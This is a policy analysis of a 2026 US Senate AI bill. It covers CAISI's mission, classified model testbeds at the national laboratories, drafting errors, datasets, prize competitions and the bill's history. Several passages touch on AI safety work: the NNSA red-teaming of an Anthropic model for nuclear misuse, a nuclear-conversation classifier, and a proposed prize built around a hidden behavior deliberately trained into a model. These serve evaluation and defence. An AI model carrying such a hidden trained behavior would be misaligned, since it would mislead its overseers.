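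The Department of Energy's order of 5 August, *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), sets the rules for federal customers. Before a laboratory accepts a project, a federal official must certify that the work suits the laboratory's mission, will not harm the department's programs or burden the department later, and will not put the laboratory in direct competition with private companies. The last condition could matter for AI because private companies already sell tests of AI models. NIST would find it easier to justify a classified weapons test than a routine check of a chatbot's accuracy.

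The order also allows a "master scope of work", under which the department approves a broad description once and the laboratory can then start individual projects that fit it. That would suit AI testing, where a new model may arrive every few weeks. Classified work needs specific approval from a security official before it can use this faster route.

The laboratories have no public price for testing an AI model, so the estimates below of what this could cost CAISI rest on assumptions. They assume that four specialists spend three months testing one model, that each specialist costs $500,000 a year including overhead, and that the tests use 50,000 hours of AI chip time at $2 an hour.

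| Cost of testing one model | Calculation | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists | 4 people × ¼ year × $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Computing | 50,000 hours × $2 | $100,000 |
| Administrative charge | 1% of $600,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | | $606,000 |

If CAISI paid the whole bill from a budget of $10 million, one such test would take about 6 percent of it. Testing four models a year would cost $2.4 million, or 24 percent of the budget, and testing ten would take 61 percent. If costs were half as high, four models would still take 12 percent. CAISI could afford to send the laboratories a few important models, but not every new one.

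The true cost to CAISI might be lower. Another part of NIST could contribute, and the Secretary of Energy, who jointly heads the program, could spend the Department of Energy's money on its own tests, since section 104(b) requires payment only for resources provided to someone else. Funding tests this way would give the Secretary more say than NIST's director over which tests happened, because the department has far more money to spend on them.

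### Which secretary could waive payment?

Section 104(c) allows "the Secretary" to waive the payment rules but does not identify which secretary. Section 102 defines the term as the Secretary of Energy, but only for that section, and the general definitions at the start of the title don't include it.

Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Energy must already charge outside customers for direct costs and overhead, and can waive only the administrative charge, which may not exceed 3 percent. Waiving that charge would save CAISI $6,000 in the example above, while the waiver in section 104(c) could apparently save it the whole $606,000.

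The wording suggests that the Secretary of Commerce holds the waiver power. A waiver must serve "the missions of the Department of Commerce", which the head of that department is best placed to judge. The Secretary of Commerce is also the only secretary that section 104 mentions before the waiver. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, copies most of these provisions and gives the power to the Secretary of Commerce by name. But the draft is only weak evidence of what the senators meant, because it dates from June, more than three months after their bill.

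But this reading would let one department excuse itself from paying another. It is also hard to reconcile with section 104(d), because if NIST paid nothing, the Department of Energy would presumably have to pay the laboratories' staff. The two provisions are compatible only if "monetary resources" means cash and excludes the labor and computing time that cash buys.

"The Secretary" in the waiver still more likely means the Secretary of Commerce, though the power might be of little use in practice. The Department of Energy decides which outside projects its laboratories accept, and it could turn down unpaid work by saying it would harm the department's own programs. Adding "of Commerce" or "of Energy" to the waiver would settle who holds the power. The sponsors would then have to decide whether they want one department to do unpaid work for another.

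### Could the laboratories see the models they test?

The other drafting problem is more serious. Section 102(j) limits access to a company's confidential content to the company itself and "the Institute", which section 102 defines as NIST. As in section 101, the company decides what is confidential. The program's purpose is to have laboratories help test models, but the laboratories are not part of NIST, so they could not lawfully access an unreleased model that its developer had marked as confidential.

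The restriction would exclude even the Secretary of Energy, who would jointly head the program. Yet the bill's next paragraph allows the secretary to release aggregated information drawn from companies' content, which is strange if nobody in the department can see that content. This is almost certainly a drafting mistake. Both this restriction and the unclear waiver appear word for word in the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), the revised text of the earlier bill, so there has been time to notice the mistake.

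To get around this, a lawyer might argue that a laboratory working for NIST under a contract acts as part of NIST. That argument is weak, because section 102 refers to NIST and the national laboratories separately, and most of the people who would do the testing work for the laboratories' contractors. The developer could instead leave its model unmarked, but it would then lose the protection from public records requests that the same subsection offers.

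NIST could also keep the model and run tests that a laboratory had written. This would work for a set of ordinary questions but would work badly for nuclear weapons, where the questions and correct answers may both be secret and the specialist needs to respond to what the model has just written. A laboratory could use a customer account to test a model already on sale, but the government most wants to test models before their release.

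A court would probably try to read section 102(j) in a way that lets the program function. The more immediate risk is delay while lawyers for NIST, the Department of Energy and the developer each look for a reading they can accept. The Senate could fix this simply by adopting the wording of the House draft, which gives access to "the personnel of the Program", a phrase that presumably includes laboratory staff.

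In 2024, the Future of Life Institute proposed a narrower change, an exception to the confidentiality rule in section 101 that would let the AI Safety Institute share information that served national security with agencies such as the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. A similar exception in section 102 might let the laboratories run weapons tests, but probably not ordinary tests.

### The materials testbed

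Section 103 differs from the rest of the program because it is about using AI to advance materials science, energy storage and manufacturing, rather than testing it, the subject of section 102.

The section covers autonomous laboratories, in which an AI system chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the system uses the result to choose the next one. A laboratory looking for a better battery material could try many more mixtures this way than chemists could prepare by hand. It also covers AI combined with robotics or with quantum computers.

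The Secretaries of Commerce and Energy may use the testbed program for this work but don't have to. If they do, they must support the technology with software, workforce development tools and "uncertainty quantification" (estimating how far a prediction could be from the truth). They must also produce benchmark data and tools for comparing models. NIST is well suited to this part because it has spent more than a century making the kind of reliable measurements needed to check an AI model's predictions, such as whether an alloy will survive a certain temperature.

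The section's heading describes a testbed to "identify, test, and synthesize new materials", but its text doesn't require anyone to make a new material. Its last paragraph is also missing a verb, clearly "use", where it says the secretaries "may [...] the program established under section 102(b)". Section 103 has no expiry date of its own, but the program it depends on does.

### What the laboratories already do

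The laboratories have been testing AI models for weapons risks since at least 2024. That April, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA specialists examined whether people could misuse the model for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

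The work later produced a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that the company built it with NNSA and the laboratories to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that NNSA contributed a list of warning signs and that the developers checked the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts.

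The classifier was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests, but that figure combines missed threats with false alarms. Almost all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce many more mistaken warnings than correct ones. Anthropic had already begun using the classifier on real conversations with Claude and reported good early results.

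The list of warning signs is probably the most useful part of this example for the testbeds. It let NNSA share some of its specialists' knowledge with a company without revealing secret weapons information. The classified testbeds in section 102 would need many similar ways to describe problems to developers, who otherwise couldn't fix them.

The laboratories also do cybersecurity work with developers. Anthropic supplied Claude for a project with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which contributed expertise and equipment that links computers to physical machinery. The equipment made the tests more realistic than software alone would have.

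The largest AI effort at the laboratories is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated) describes it as a single system that combines the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI. Anthropic is one of the companies taking part. NIST joined on 4 August and is running two of its efforts through its Centers for AI in Manufacturing and Critical Infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

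The Genesis Mission's main purpose is to speed up science, so it overlaps heavily with section 103. The secretaries could already pursue most of the materials work through the mission. Section 103 would add little beyond the requirement for benchmark data and comparison tools.

NNSA works with Anthropic under an arrangement that either side can end, and other companies have no right to the same treatment. Section 102 would require the government to offer testing to every seller of foundation models and to develop methods that others can repeat. It would also involve NIST, whose experience in measurement could help turn one laboratory's judgment of one model into a test that gives comparable results for many models.

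A clause in Section 104(a) could hinder independent testing. It requires the Secretary of Commerce to prevent any duplication between work under this part of the bill and the activities of the Department of Energy's research bodies or "relevant industries". This makes sense for buying supercomputers, but independent testers often repeat a test that a developer has already run to see whether the result holds up, and a company could call that duplication. The sponsors presumably did not intend this, and an exception for checking earlier results would remove the doubt.

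The same clause does not cover the National Security Agency (NSA), where the risk of duplication is now greatest. In June 2026, after the senators introduced their bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that NSA's director helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the models go to selected partners.

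Liu objects that nobody outside the process can catch NSA's mistakes. She proposes having independent, government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. The testbeds could provide a similar check, since the bill would have the national laboratories test for autonomous hacking too, in classified facilities if necessary. But the bill does not require NSA to share its methods or results with the laboratories, so a developer might have to undergo two secret tests of the same ability, with no one responsible for comparing the results.

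## What does the bill do about datasets, prizes, allies and regulation?

Sections 111, 121, 201 and 202 of the U.S. Senate bill cover public data for training AI, prizes for solving technical problems, cooperation with allies on standards, and federal rules that may slow AI development. None of them is about testing AI models, and none mentions CAISI. Much of the work would go to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

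These sections would make officials write lists, criteria and reports, but the expensive steps are optional.

| Section | What officials must do | What they may do | Reports to Congress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 201, datasets | List priorities and identify 20 datasets | Create or improve the datasets | One within a year |
| 202, prizes | List priorities, choose challenges and define the problems | Hold competitions and award prizes | One after each prize and one every two years, plus two from GAO |
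| 111, allies | Try to form coalitions and set criteria for partners | Work separately with emerging economies | None, unless China qualifies |
| 121, regulation | Nothing except the report | Nothing | One from GAO within a year |

### Twenty datasets

Some of the most useful data for AI comes from research that no company would have paid for. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that federal science agencies help fund. Section 201 is an attempt to get more resources like this.

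OSTP's director would have to list priorities for federal investment in public datasets for training and evaluating AI systems, and find somewhere to host the data. The director must favor data that would advance new AI systems in the public interest, data from federally funded research, and data that private companies are unlikely to pay for. The director must also identify 20 datasets from federally funded research as priorities and take public comments before finalizing the list.

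The bill adds twelve considerations, including the data's usefulness to sectors such as agriculture and health care, whether it represents the whole US population, the security risks of releasing it, and its fit with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The director only has to consider these points, and could probably find one to justify almost any dataset.

The interagency committee that coordinates federal AI research "may" start projects to create or improve the datasets, but it is not required to, and Section 201 authorizes no money. An administration could therefore comply by naming 20 datasets without building any. An agency that does create or improve a dataset must add it to the data inventory that federal law already requires it to keep. The sponsors' summary, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, describes this as directing science agencies to make curated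 datasets available for public use, which is stronger than the text.

The privacy and security limits are mandatory. The committee would have to follow federal privacy law, including the standards for the National Secure Data Service, a project to give researchers protected access to government data. Section 201 would not force anyone to disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or privileged material, and agencies could generally still withhold information from a public dataset.

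The committee must also prevent data sharing with any country whose conduct the Secretary of Commerce considers harmful to US national security or foreign policy. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the section, because anyone can download a public dataset. The rule probably covers only direct exchanges with another government, since the committee could hardly make anything public if it covered publication too.

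Within a year of enactment, OSTP's director would have to report to the Senate Commerce and House Science committees on lessons learned from developing the datasets. The report would also have to recommend standards for data that is ready for AI training, incentives for researchers to release their data, and secure computing facilities for restricted federal data. But the bill sets no deadline for the list of priorities, so the report could arrive before OSTP had chosen any datasets.

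One clause refers to data programs under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump had already rescinded. The mistake is probably harmless because the clause also covers "any successor program".

### Prizes that agencies may offer

Section 202 would let OSTP and the interagency committee set up a program of prize competitions for AI, which the bill calls grand challenges. In a prize competition, an agency describes a problem and pays whoever solves it, instead of choosing a researcher in advance and paying for the attempt.

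The bill is inconsistent about whether they would have to establish the program. It says they "may establish" it within a year of enactment, but the next paragraph calls it "the program required". The program is almost certainly optional, because the sentence that creates it uses "may". Read strictly, the deadline would mean the option lapses after a year.

The preparation, however, is compulsory. OSTP and the committee must list priorities and review them every year. The directors of OSTP, NIST and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, must each choose challenges, as must the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. For each challenge, OSTP's director must publish a precise statement of the problem, targets, measures of success and a way to check the results. Competitors would find these through Challenge.gov, the government's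 website for prize competitions.

The bill suggests 14 priorities, all of them optional. Several concern the safety of AI itself:

- interpretability, which means working out how a model arrives at its answers;
- control and steerability, which concern keeping a system within limits and directing what it does;
- robustness against foreign adversaries;
- methods to prevent the malicious use of AI.

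The other suggestions include the physical limits of transistors, modeling a single cell, ship propulsion, detecting fentanyl at the border, and modernizing old government software. A future OSTP director could choose only from these and leave out safety.

The requirement for measures of success would be most useful in a field like interpretability, where researchers disagree about what counts as a good explanation of a model. For example, NSF could have judges train a hidden behavior into a model, so that they know the right answer, and award the prize to the first team to find it. The winning method might still fail on a behavior that arose by accident, so the rules would need to include harder cases.

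Section 202 would let the Department of Commerce, the Department of Transportation and NSF hold competitions. They could also fund other research or use challenge-based acquisitions, in which the government buys from suppliers that perform well on a set task. Congress would have to appropriate money for all of this, because the bill provides none.

Section 202's permission to hold prize competitions adds little, because these agencies already have it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions*, last updated in April 2020, a 2010 law lets the head of any federal agency hold prize competitions that advance the agency's mission. That law also lets agencies accept private donations for the prize money. Section 202 would mainly add coordination by having several agencies work from one list of problems.

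The choice of agencies is odd, because only one of the three, NSF, is among the nine that the Congressional Research Service lists as accounting for most federal prize competitions from fiscal year 2014 to 2018. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Challenges and Prize Competitions* counted two technology challenges from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which is part of the Department of Commerce, compared with 69 from NASA and the National Institutes of Health together. DARPA has much more experience than Commerce or Transportation, but section 202 gives it a role only in choosing challenges. DARPA could still pay for a competition under its own prize authority, which dates from 1999.

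The rules on who may win a prize largely repeat existing law. A company must be incorporated and have its main place of business in the United States, and an individual must be a citizen or permanent resident, even as a member of a team. This would exclude foreign doctoral students at American universities on student visas, a group that includes many AI researchers. All research for a competition would also have to take place in the United States.

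Section 202 would expire five years after enactment, but agencies would keep their general power to offer prizes.

### Do federal prizes work?

Federal prizes have become much more common, but few people have checked how well they work. Agencies offered $247,000 in prize money under the 2010 law in fiscal year 2011 and more than $37 million in fiscal year 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Celebrating Record Years in Prize Competitions and Citizen Science* (Kempe, 2024) describes fiscal years 2021 and 2022 as record years, so the growth seems to have continued. *Prize Competitions and the Genesis Mission*, from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, counted 607 federal competitions from 2020 to 2025.

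These figures measure activity rather than results. The Congressional Research Service found "limited information" on whether prizes spur innovation and reported that researchers had systematically evaluated only a few of them.

The best argument for prizes is that the government pays only for success. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert in under 10 hours. No vehicle finished, and DARPA kept its money. The teams had to cover their own costs, however, so a prize attracts only people who can afford to lose what they spend.

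CSET's *How Prize Competitions Enable AI Innovation* argues that competitions get results. Its most famous example is DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which computer systems competed to find and fix software flaws without human help. Famous successes are weak evidence about the typical competition, though, because most other competitions are forgotten.

Prizes also suit some of the bill's priorities better than others. Experts cited by the Congressional Research Service say prizes complement grants and contracts, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation warned in a 2014 report that they cannot replace long-term basic research. They are therefore less suited to the "fundamental understanding" of AI, one of the 14 suggestions, which may take years of work with no clear endpoint. Detecting fentanyl is a better fit because judges can hide samples and count how many each system finds.

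The median prize in fiscal year 2018 was $80,000, which would pay for about two months of a specialist's time at the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for laboratory tests. That might attract a university team, but a leading AI company would not change its research plans for it.

Section 202 would require GAO to gather better evidence by studying federal prize competitions generally. GAO would have to do the study within a year and report within 540 days. The study's eight topics match a list of questions from the Congressional Research Service almost word for word. They include whether a prize was cost-effective, whether it sped up the technology, and whether a grant or contract would have produced something similar. GAO would also have to consider whether anyone would have developed the technology without the prize. This is the most important question and the hardest to answer, because the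 winning team may already have been working on the problem.

GAO would also have to study the new AI competitions, but this part of the bill is poorly drafted. The report is due 180 days after enactment, while OSTP would have a year to set up the program, so GAO might have nothing to study. The bill also refers to the competitions under "section 5108" of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, although the section it creates is 5107. It sends both GAO reports to a Senate Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, but the committee with that name is in the House. The list of recipients omits the Senate Commerce Committee, which is handling the bill.

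### Coalitions with allies, but not China

An AI system is easier to sell abroad if other countries use the same technical standards. Section 111 would make NIST's director and the Secretary of Energy jointly responsible for coordinating federal work on international AI standards and communicating about it with companies and "like-minded" governments. Under section 101, CAISI would do its own technical work with foreign counterparts.

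NIST's director, whom section 111 calls by the additional title of Under Secretary of Commerce, "shall seek to form" coalitions with those governments. This is an order to try, since foreign governments can refuse. The coalitions would:

- support standards that companies take the lead in writing;
- encourage international bodies to adopt American standards;
- promote approaches to AI governance that favor innovation and counter the influence of adversaries;
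- share research, data and expertise;
- identify ways to protect AI models from cyberattacks;
- protect technology and research from exploitation by adversaries.

The Secretaries of Commerce, Energy and State, together with "the Director", would have to write "technology trust criteria" for partners. Partners would need to be highly advanced in science and technology and have adequate intellectual property protection, safety standards, ways of managing AI risks, research security measures and export controls. The criteria would also have to support the World Trade Organization's principles for standards, such as openness and consensus. The bill sets no thresholds, so the officials would have plenty of discretion. Britain and Japan would presumably qualify.

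Many emerging economies would not, and this could work against the aim of spreading American standards. In the International Organization for Standardization, each member country has one vote, so a small group of rich allies cannot win a ballot alone. Section 111 does let the United States work with emerging economies separately, which it would need to do.

Under section 111, China could not join a coalition until the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) found, in its annual report to Congress, that China had kept the commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

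That is very unlikely. When USTR (2025) released the 2024 report, Katherine Tai, Biden's trade representative, said that China still had a "state-directed, non-market approach" after 23 years of WTO membership. USTR has since published another report and begun work on the next. Its *Request for Comments and Notice of Public Hearing Concerning China’s Compliance* (2026) scheduled a hearing for 30 September. On 2 October, The Star's *US criticises China’s WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026) reported that a senior US trade official had accused Beijing of targeting entire industrial sectors for global dominance.

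The condition also has little to do with AI. The specific trade concerns in USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) include poultry, cosmetics and films shown in theaters, so in principle a dispute over poultry could keep China out of a coalition on AI standards. The sponsors could exclude China permanently if that is their aim, but a condition about its conduct on AI would make more sense if they want to leave it a way in.

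Even if China were found compliant, admitting it would require the same four officials to explain to Congress why exchanging information with China served national security. They would also have to assess the risk of losing valuable technology, explain how they would address human rights concerns, and judge whether they could monitor China's compliance with its promises. One of the four is "the Director", a term section 111 never defines. It most likely means NIST's director, but it could mean OSTP's.

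The exclusion applies only to coalitions under section 111. The president could still negotiate with China about AI outside those coalitions, and American engineers could keep working alongside Chinese engineers in international standards bodies, because the section expressly protects participation in them.

### A report on rules that slow AI

Section 121 would require GAO to send Congress a report on "regulatory impediments to innovation" in AI within a year of enactment, but would not itself change any regulation. The report would give significant examples of federal laws and regulations that affect AI innovation, including small companies' ability to compete, and examples of infrastructure and energy rules that "unduly burden" AI. GAO would also have to evaluate how well federal agencies are adopting AI, including for fighting fraud, and recommend ways to speed up innovation.

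GAO would have to consider the effect of voluntary standards that the government helped write, which could include CAISI's own guidance. A small company may feel it has to follow a voluntary standard if its customers expect it to, and GAO could check whether the cost keeps such companies out of the market.

The section's heading refers to "risks and obstacles", but the bill mostly requires GAO to report on obstacles. GAO would not have to examine what a burdensome rule protects, or whether a gap in the rules exposes people to harm. A rule that delays a new data center may also keep a town's water clean, and Congress would need to know both before repealing it. GAO could choose to include the benefits, and the report would be better if it did.

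The report would cover only federal rules. It would not have to look at state AI laws, which many technology companies consider a bigger problem, and section 121 would not override those laws.

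## How does the 2026 bill differ from the version that failed in 2024?

S. 3952 is the second version of this bill. Senator Cantwell introduced the first, S. 4178, on 18 April 2024, with Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn as cosponsors. The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote it that July, and most of the 2026 text comes from that rewrite, including the sentence that defines the office's mission.

Senator Todd Young's office traces the bill to his and Cantwell's FUTURE of AI Act of 2020, which created the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers. Some of the bill's provisions, including the coalition with allies, came from the panel's reports. The panel's legal basis is the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of the annual defense policy bill, the same route the senators hoped to use in 2024.

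### How the 2024 bill failed

The Commerce Committee pulled the 2024 bill from a scheduled markup in May, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) shows that the committee, which Cantwell then chaired, approved the bill by voice vote on 31 July. A voice vote doesn't record how many members were opposed, but the bill certainly had opponents.

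The main critic was Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, who complained that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute", according to MeriTalk. He objected more broadly to Biden's 2023 executive order, which in his view had NIST guiding agencies and companies toward standards for regulating AI. The committee rejected several of his amendments aimed at that order.

The AI policy news site Transformer reported in *Senate Commerce Committee advances* that several Cruz amendments passed, including one against AI ethics policies. That amendment became section 304 of the revised bill. It would have required the president, within seven days of enactment, to prohibit any federal policy that promoted one of 13 listed ideas. Some were general claims about race and sex, such as that the United States is fundamentally racist. Others were about AI, including the idea that developers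 should design systems "in an equitable way" that prevents disparate impacts (worse results for some groups than for others).

NIST has measured for years whether face recognition software makes more mistakes with some groups of people. Under Section 304, it could probably have kept measuring, but the section might have barred it from advising a company to fix the difference.

Cruz also wanted more oversight of international agreements on AI, according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024). The revised bill excludes China from the coalitions with allies and requires a report to Congress before China could join. The April bill had neither provision, so both may be a response to Cruz.

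DLA Piper warned that the November elections left little time after the markup for votes in the full Senate, and suggested the defense policy bill as another way to pass S. 4178. Congress enacted the defense bill that December without including it.

The 2024 bill had nine sponsors by December, according to the U.S. Senate record. They included the Republicans Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader. Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule, but he couldn't pass the bill quickly if a senator objected, and a full debate would have taken days he needed for spending bills and nominations.

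Cantwell formally reported the bill to the Senate on 18 December, 140 days after the committee approved it and 16 days before that Congress ended. According to the legislation tracker LegiList (2024), she did so without a written report, the document in which a committee usually explains a bill section by section. The Senate placed the bill on its calendar and took no further action.

The closest House bill was the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a similar center at NIST under another name. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, but the full House never voted on it. Even if both chambers had passed bills, they would have needed to agree on a single text. After Republicans won the White House and the Senate in November, Cruz had little reason to compromise over an institute that the next president might close.

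### The three texts side by side

The Senate print from December 2024 contains both the bill as Cantwell introduced it and the committee's replacement. This table compares both versions with the 2026 bill.

| Subject | April 2024, as introduced | 2024, after the committee's changes | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the office | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
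| Mission | Help develop best practices for assessing AI, help agencies use AI, and promote standards and innovation | Help develop best practices for assessing AI | Same as after the committee's changes |
| Functions | 20 | 7 | 17 |
| Safety and risk | Research on model safety, and guidelines for tracking harmful incidents | Neither | Neither, but adds work on safeguards against weapons development |
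| Money | No sum for the office, which could accept gifts | No sum for the office, but up to $1.25 million a year for a new NIST foundation | No sum for the office, and no foundation |
| Confidentiality | No FOIA exemption | FOIA exemption and limits on access | Same as after the committee's changes |
| Foreign access | No ban on using the office's resources | Ban on entities under the influence of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Same as after the committee's changes |
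| Testbeds | NIST leads and starts within 180 days, with no end date | NIST and the Department of Energy lead jointly, start within a year and stop after seven | Same, plus a hackathon |
| Grand challenges | At least three prizes or other investments, if Congress provides money; 5 suggested priorities | Optional; 9 suggested priorities | Optional; 14 suggested priorities |
| Temporary fellows | No special rules | Certifications and audits | Certifications and audits |

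### What the committee changed in 2024

The April bill gave the office a much clearer focus on safety. The office would have done measurement research on "system and model safety", worked with other agencies and companies to regularly evaluate what AI systems can do, and examined how foundation models behave after someone retrains them. It would also have written guidelines for tracking incidents in which AI causes harm and shared data on them with allies. The committee cut all of these from the list of functions.

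The committee made smaller changes in the same direction. In April, the bill defined red-teaming as adversarial testing to find "risks, flaws, and vulnerabilities", such as harmful outputs. The committee ended the definition after "structured adversarial testing efforts of an artificial intelligence system", which removed any mention of what testers should look for. It also changed what blue-teaming would address, from "risks and negative impacts" to the "reliability" of AI systems.

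The committee made the testbed program less open. The April bill would have had the program test foundation models for accuracy, effectiveness and bias, and publish reports for a general audience where officials thought it appropriate. The committee kept the voluntary tests but removed these criteria and the provision for public reports. It also added the confidentiality rule that may prevent the national laboratories from seeing the models they are meant to test.

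The committee weakened the office by removing the provision that created its director. Under the April bill, the director would have reported directly to the head of NIST and could have hired staff, made grants, signed contracts and accepted gifts. Section 104 of the committee's text still mentioned the director, and the 2026 bill also mentions a director without creating the post.

The committee's rewrite also made many programs optional, and they remain optional in the current bill. The April version would have required agencies to fund work on priority datasets and run competitions or similar projects, as long as Congress provided the money. It would also have required NIST and the Department of Energy to create the materials testbed.

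The committee weakened the bill in some ways but strengthened it in others. It wrote the institute into NIST's governing law and cut the deadline for creating it from a year to 90 days. It also made the shorter list of functions open-ended by changing "are as follows" in the April version to "include the following". A willing director could therefore have restored much of the deleted work without asking Congress.

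The committee's cuts also explain why the sponsors' 2026 summary promises transparency documentation standards that are not in their bill. The April 2024 bill called for guidelines on such documentation, but the committee deleted them. Senator Todd Young's office also promises a multilateral research collaboration, which had its own section in the April 2024 bill until the committee removed that section in the same rewrite. The sponsors therefore seem to have written the 2026 summary by updating a description of the April 2024 bill.

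### What is new in 2026

The sponsors removed two sections before reintroducing the bill, including Cruz's directive on race, sex and equity. The Democratic sponsors had good reason to want the directive removed, and Republicans may have needed it less because Trump had signed an order in July 2025 against what he called "woke AI" in government.

The other was a proposed Foundation for Standards and Metrology, a nonprofit that could have raised private money for NIST's work and paid for fellowships, housing, travel and health insurance for visiting researchers. NIST could have given it between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year from its existing budget. The foundation would have been useful for CAISI, which has little money and competes with AI companies for staff. Young's office doesn't explain why the sponsors dropped the proposal.

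The sponsors added much more than they removed. Functions (H) to (Q) are new, as are the hackathon and five of the suggested prize priorities. Senator Todd Young's office says the new version reflects Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of CAISI.

The bill cites the Action Plan by name only once, as something to consider when choosing datasets, but its influence goes much further. Several of the additions closely follow recommendations in the plan:

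- resources to help federal agencies run their own evaluations of AI;
- meetings twice a year to share advice on building evaluations;
- minimum quality standards for scientific data used in training;
- a hackathon to test AI systems for security weaknesses;
- research on interpretability, control and robustness.

Howard Lutnick's 2025 announcement also seems to have influenced the 2026 bill. Function (A) used to cover best practices for the "reliable and secure" development of AI. In the 2026 Senate text, it covers guidelines and best practices to "measure and improve" secure development, which is very close to the first task on Lutnick's list.

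The international section adds an instruction to promote AI governance that favors innovation and counters the influence of foreign adversaries. This is a milder version of Lutnick's campaign against foreign regulation. The report on regulatory obstacles must now include examples of energy and infrastructure rules that burden AI, another concern of the Trump administration.

Much of the 2024 bill remains alongside these additions. The wording of the mission is identical except for the office's name. Five of the committee's seven functions are nearly unchanged: red-teaming and testbeds with allies, protection of training systems, blue-teaming, synthetic content, and technical work with foreign counterparts. The classified testbeds would still test for the same dangers, including autonomous hacking and biological weapons.

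### Did the sponsors drop safety or only the word?

Compared with the bill that the committee approved in 2024, the change from "safety" to "standards" is mostly a change of name. Section 101 of that bill used the word "safety" only in the institute's name, not in its mission or functions. The sponsors removed the word from the name in 2026, and it no longer appears anywhere in the section.

The larger change came in July 2024, while Biden was president and Democrats controlled the Senate. The sponsors had already accepted most of the bill's narrow view of safety in the hope of passing the earlier version, so the Trump administration is not mainly to blame for it. Cruz called the institute "radical," but the revised text gave it seven modest functions and no enforcement power.

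In some ways the 2026 bill does more for safety than the 2024 bill. CAISI would examine safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and it would provide a toolkit for responding to cyber incidents. Neither 2024 version included either task among the institute's functions. The suggested prize priorities now include methods for controlling AI systems and preventing their malicious use.

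But the longer list also makes it easier for a NIST director to avoid safety testing. The committee's seven functions were nearly all about testing, security and synthetic content, so a director would have had few other listed tasks to choose from. The 2026 list also includes job training priorities and fraud prevention, which may be worthwhile but could occupy a small staff instead.

The 2026 bill is a much weaker safety bill than the one Cantwell introduced in April 2024. Restoring the April version's functions on regular capability evaluations and tracking harmful incidents would strengthen it more than restoring the old name, which would do little. Those functions would also fit under the new name.

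## What has CAISI done without a law of its own?

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some unreleased ones. No law required CAISI to run these tests or any developer to take part. CAISI has also published evaluations of Chinese models and guidance on testing AI and securing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). It has done this on about $10 million a year. But in 2026 it lost two directors, and former officials described an arrangement with the White House that raised doubts about its independence.

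### Agreements with five developers

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Neither announcement included Meta, another large American developer.

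According to NIST, the agreements let CAISI test models before release, assess models already on the market, do research with the developers and test in classified facilities. CAISI also gives developers information they can use to improve their products.

Under Lutnick, CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit his directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. Because no statute set CAISI's mission, he could rewrite it alone, and the agreements based on it then had to change. S. 3952 would make the mission harder to change, though its wording is broad enough that a later administration could still ask developers for different terms. The gaps in coverage come instead from voluntary participation, which the bill would keep.

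CAISI has published only a small share of its evaluations, probably because companies let it test unreleased models in confidence. The bill would strengthen that confidentiality.

CAISI has made agreements with other kinds of partners too. NIST lists one with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate AI models during procurement. This can give voluntary testing practical consequences, because a federal buyer can turn down a model that does badly. CAISI also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit.

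### What CAISI found about DeepSeek

CAISI can write more freely about Chinese models because their developers often release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download the weights and run the model, so CAISI needs no permission and owes the developer no confidentiality. Trump's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

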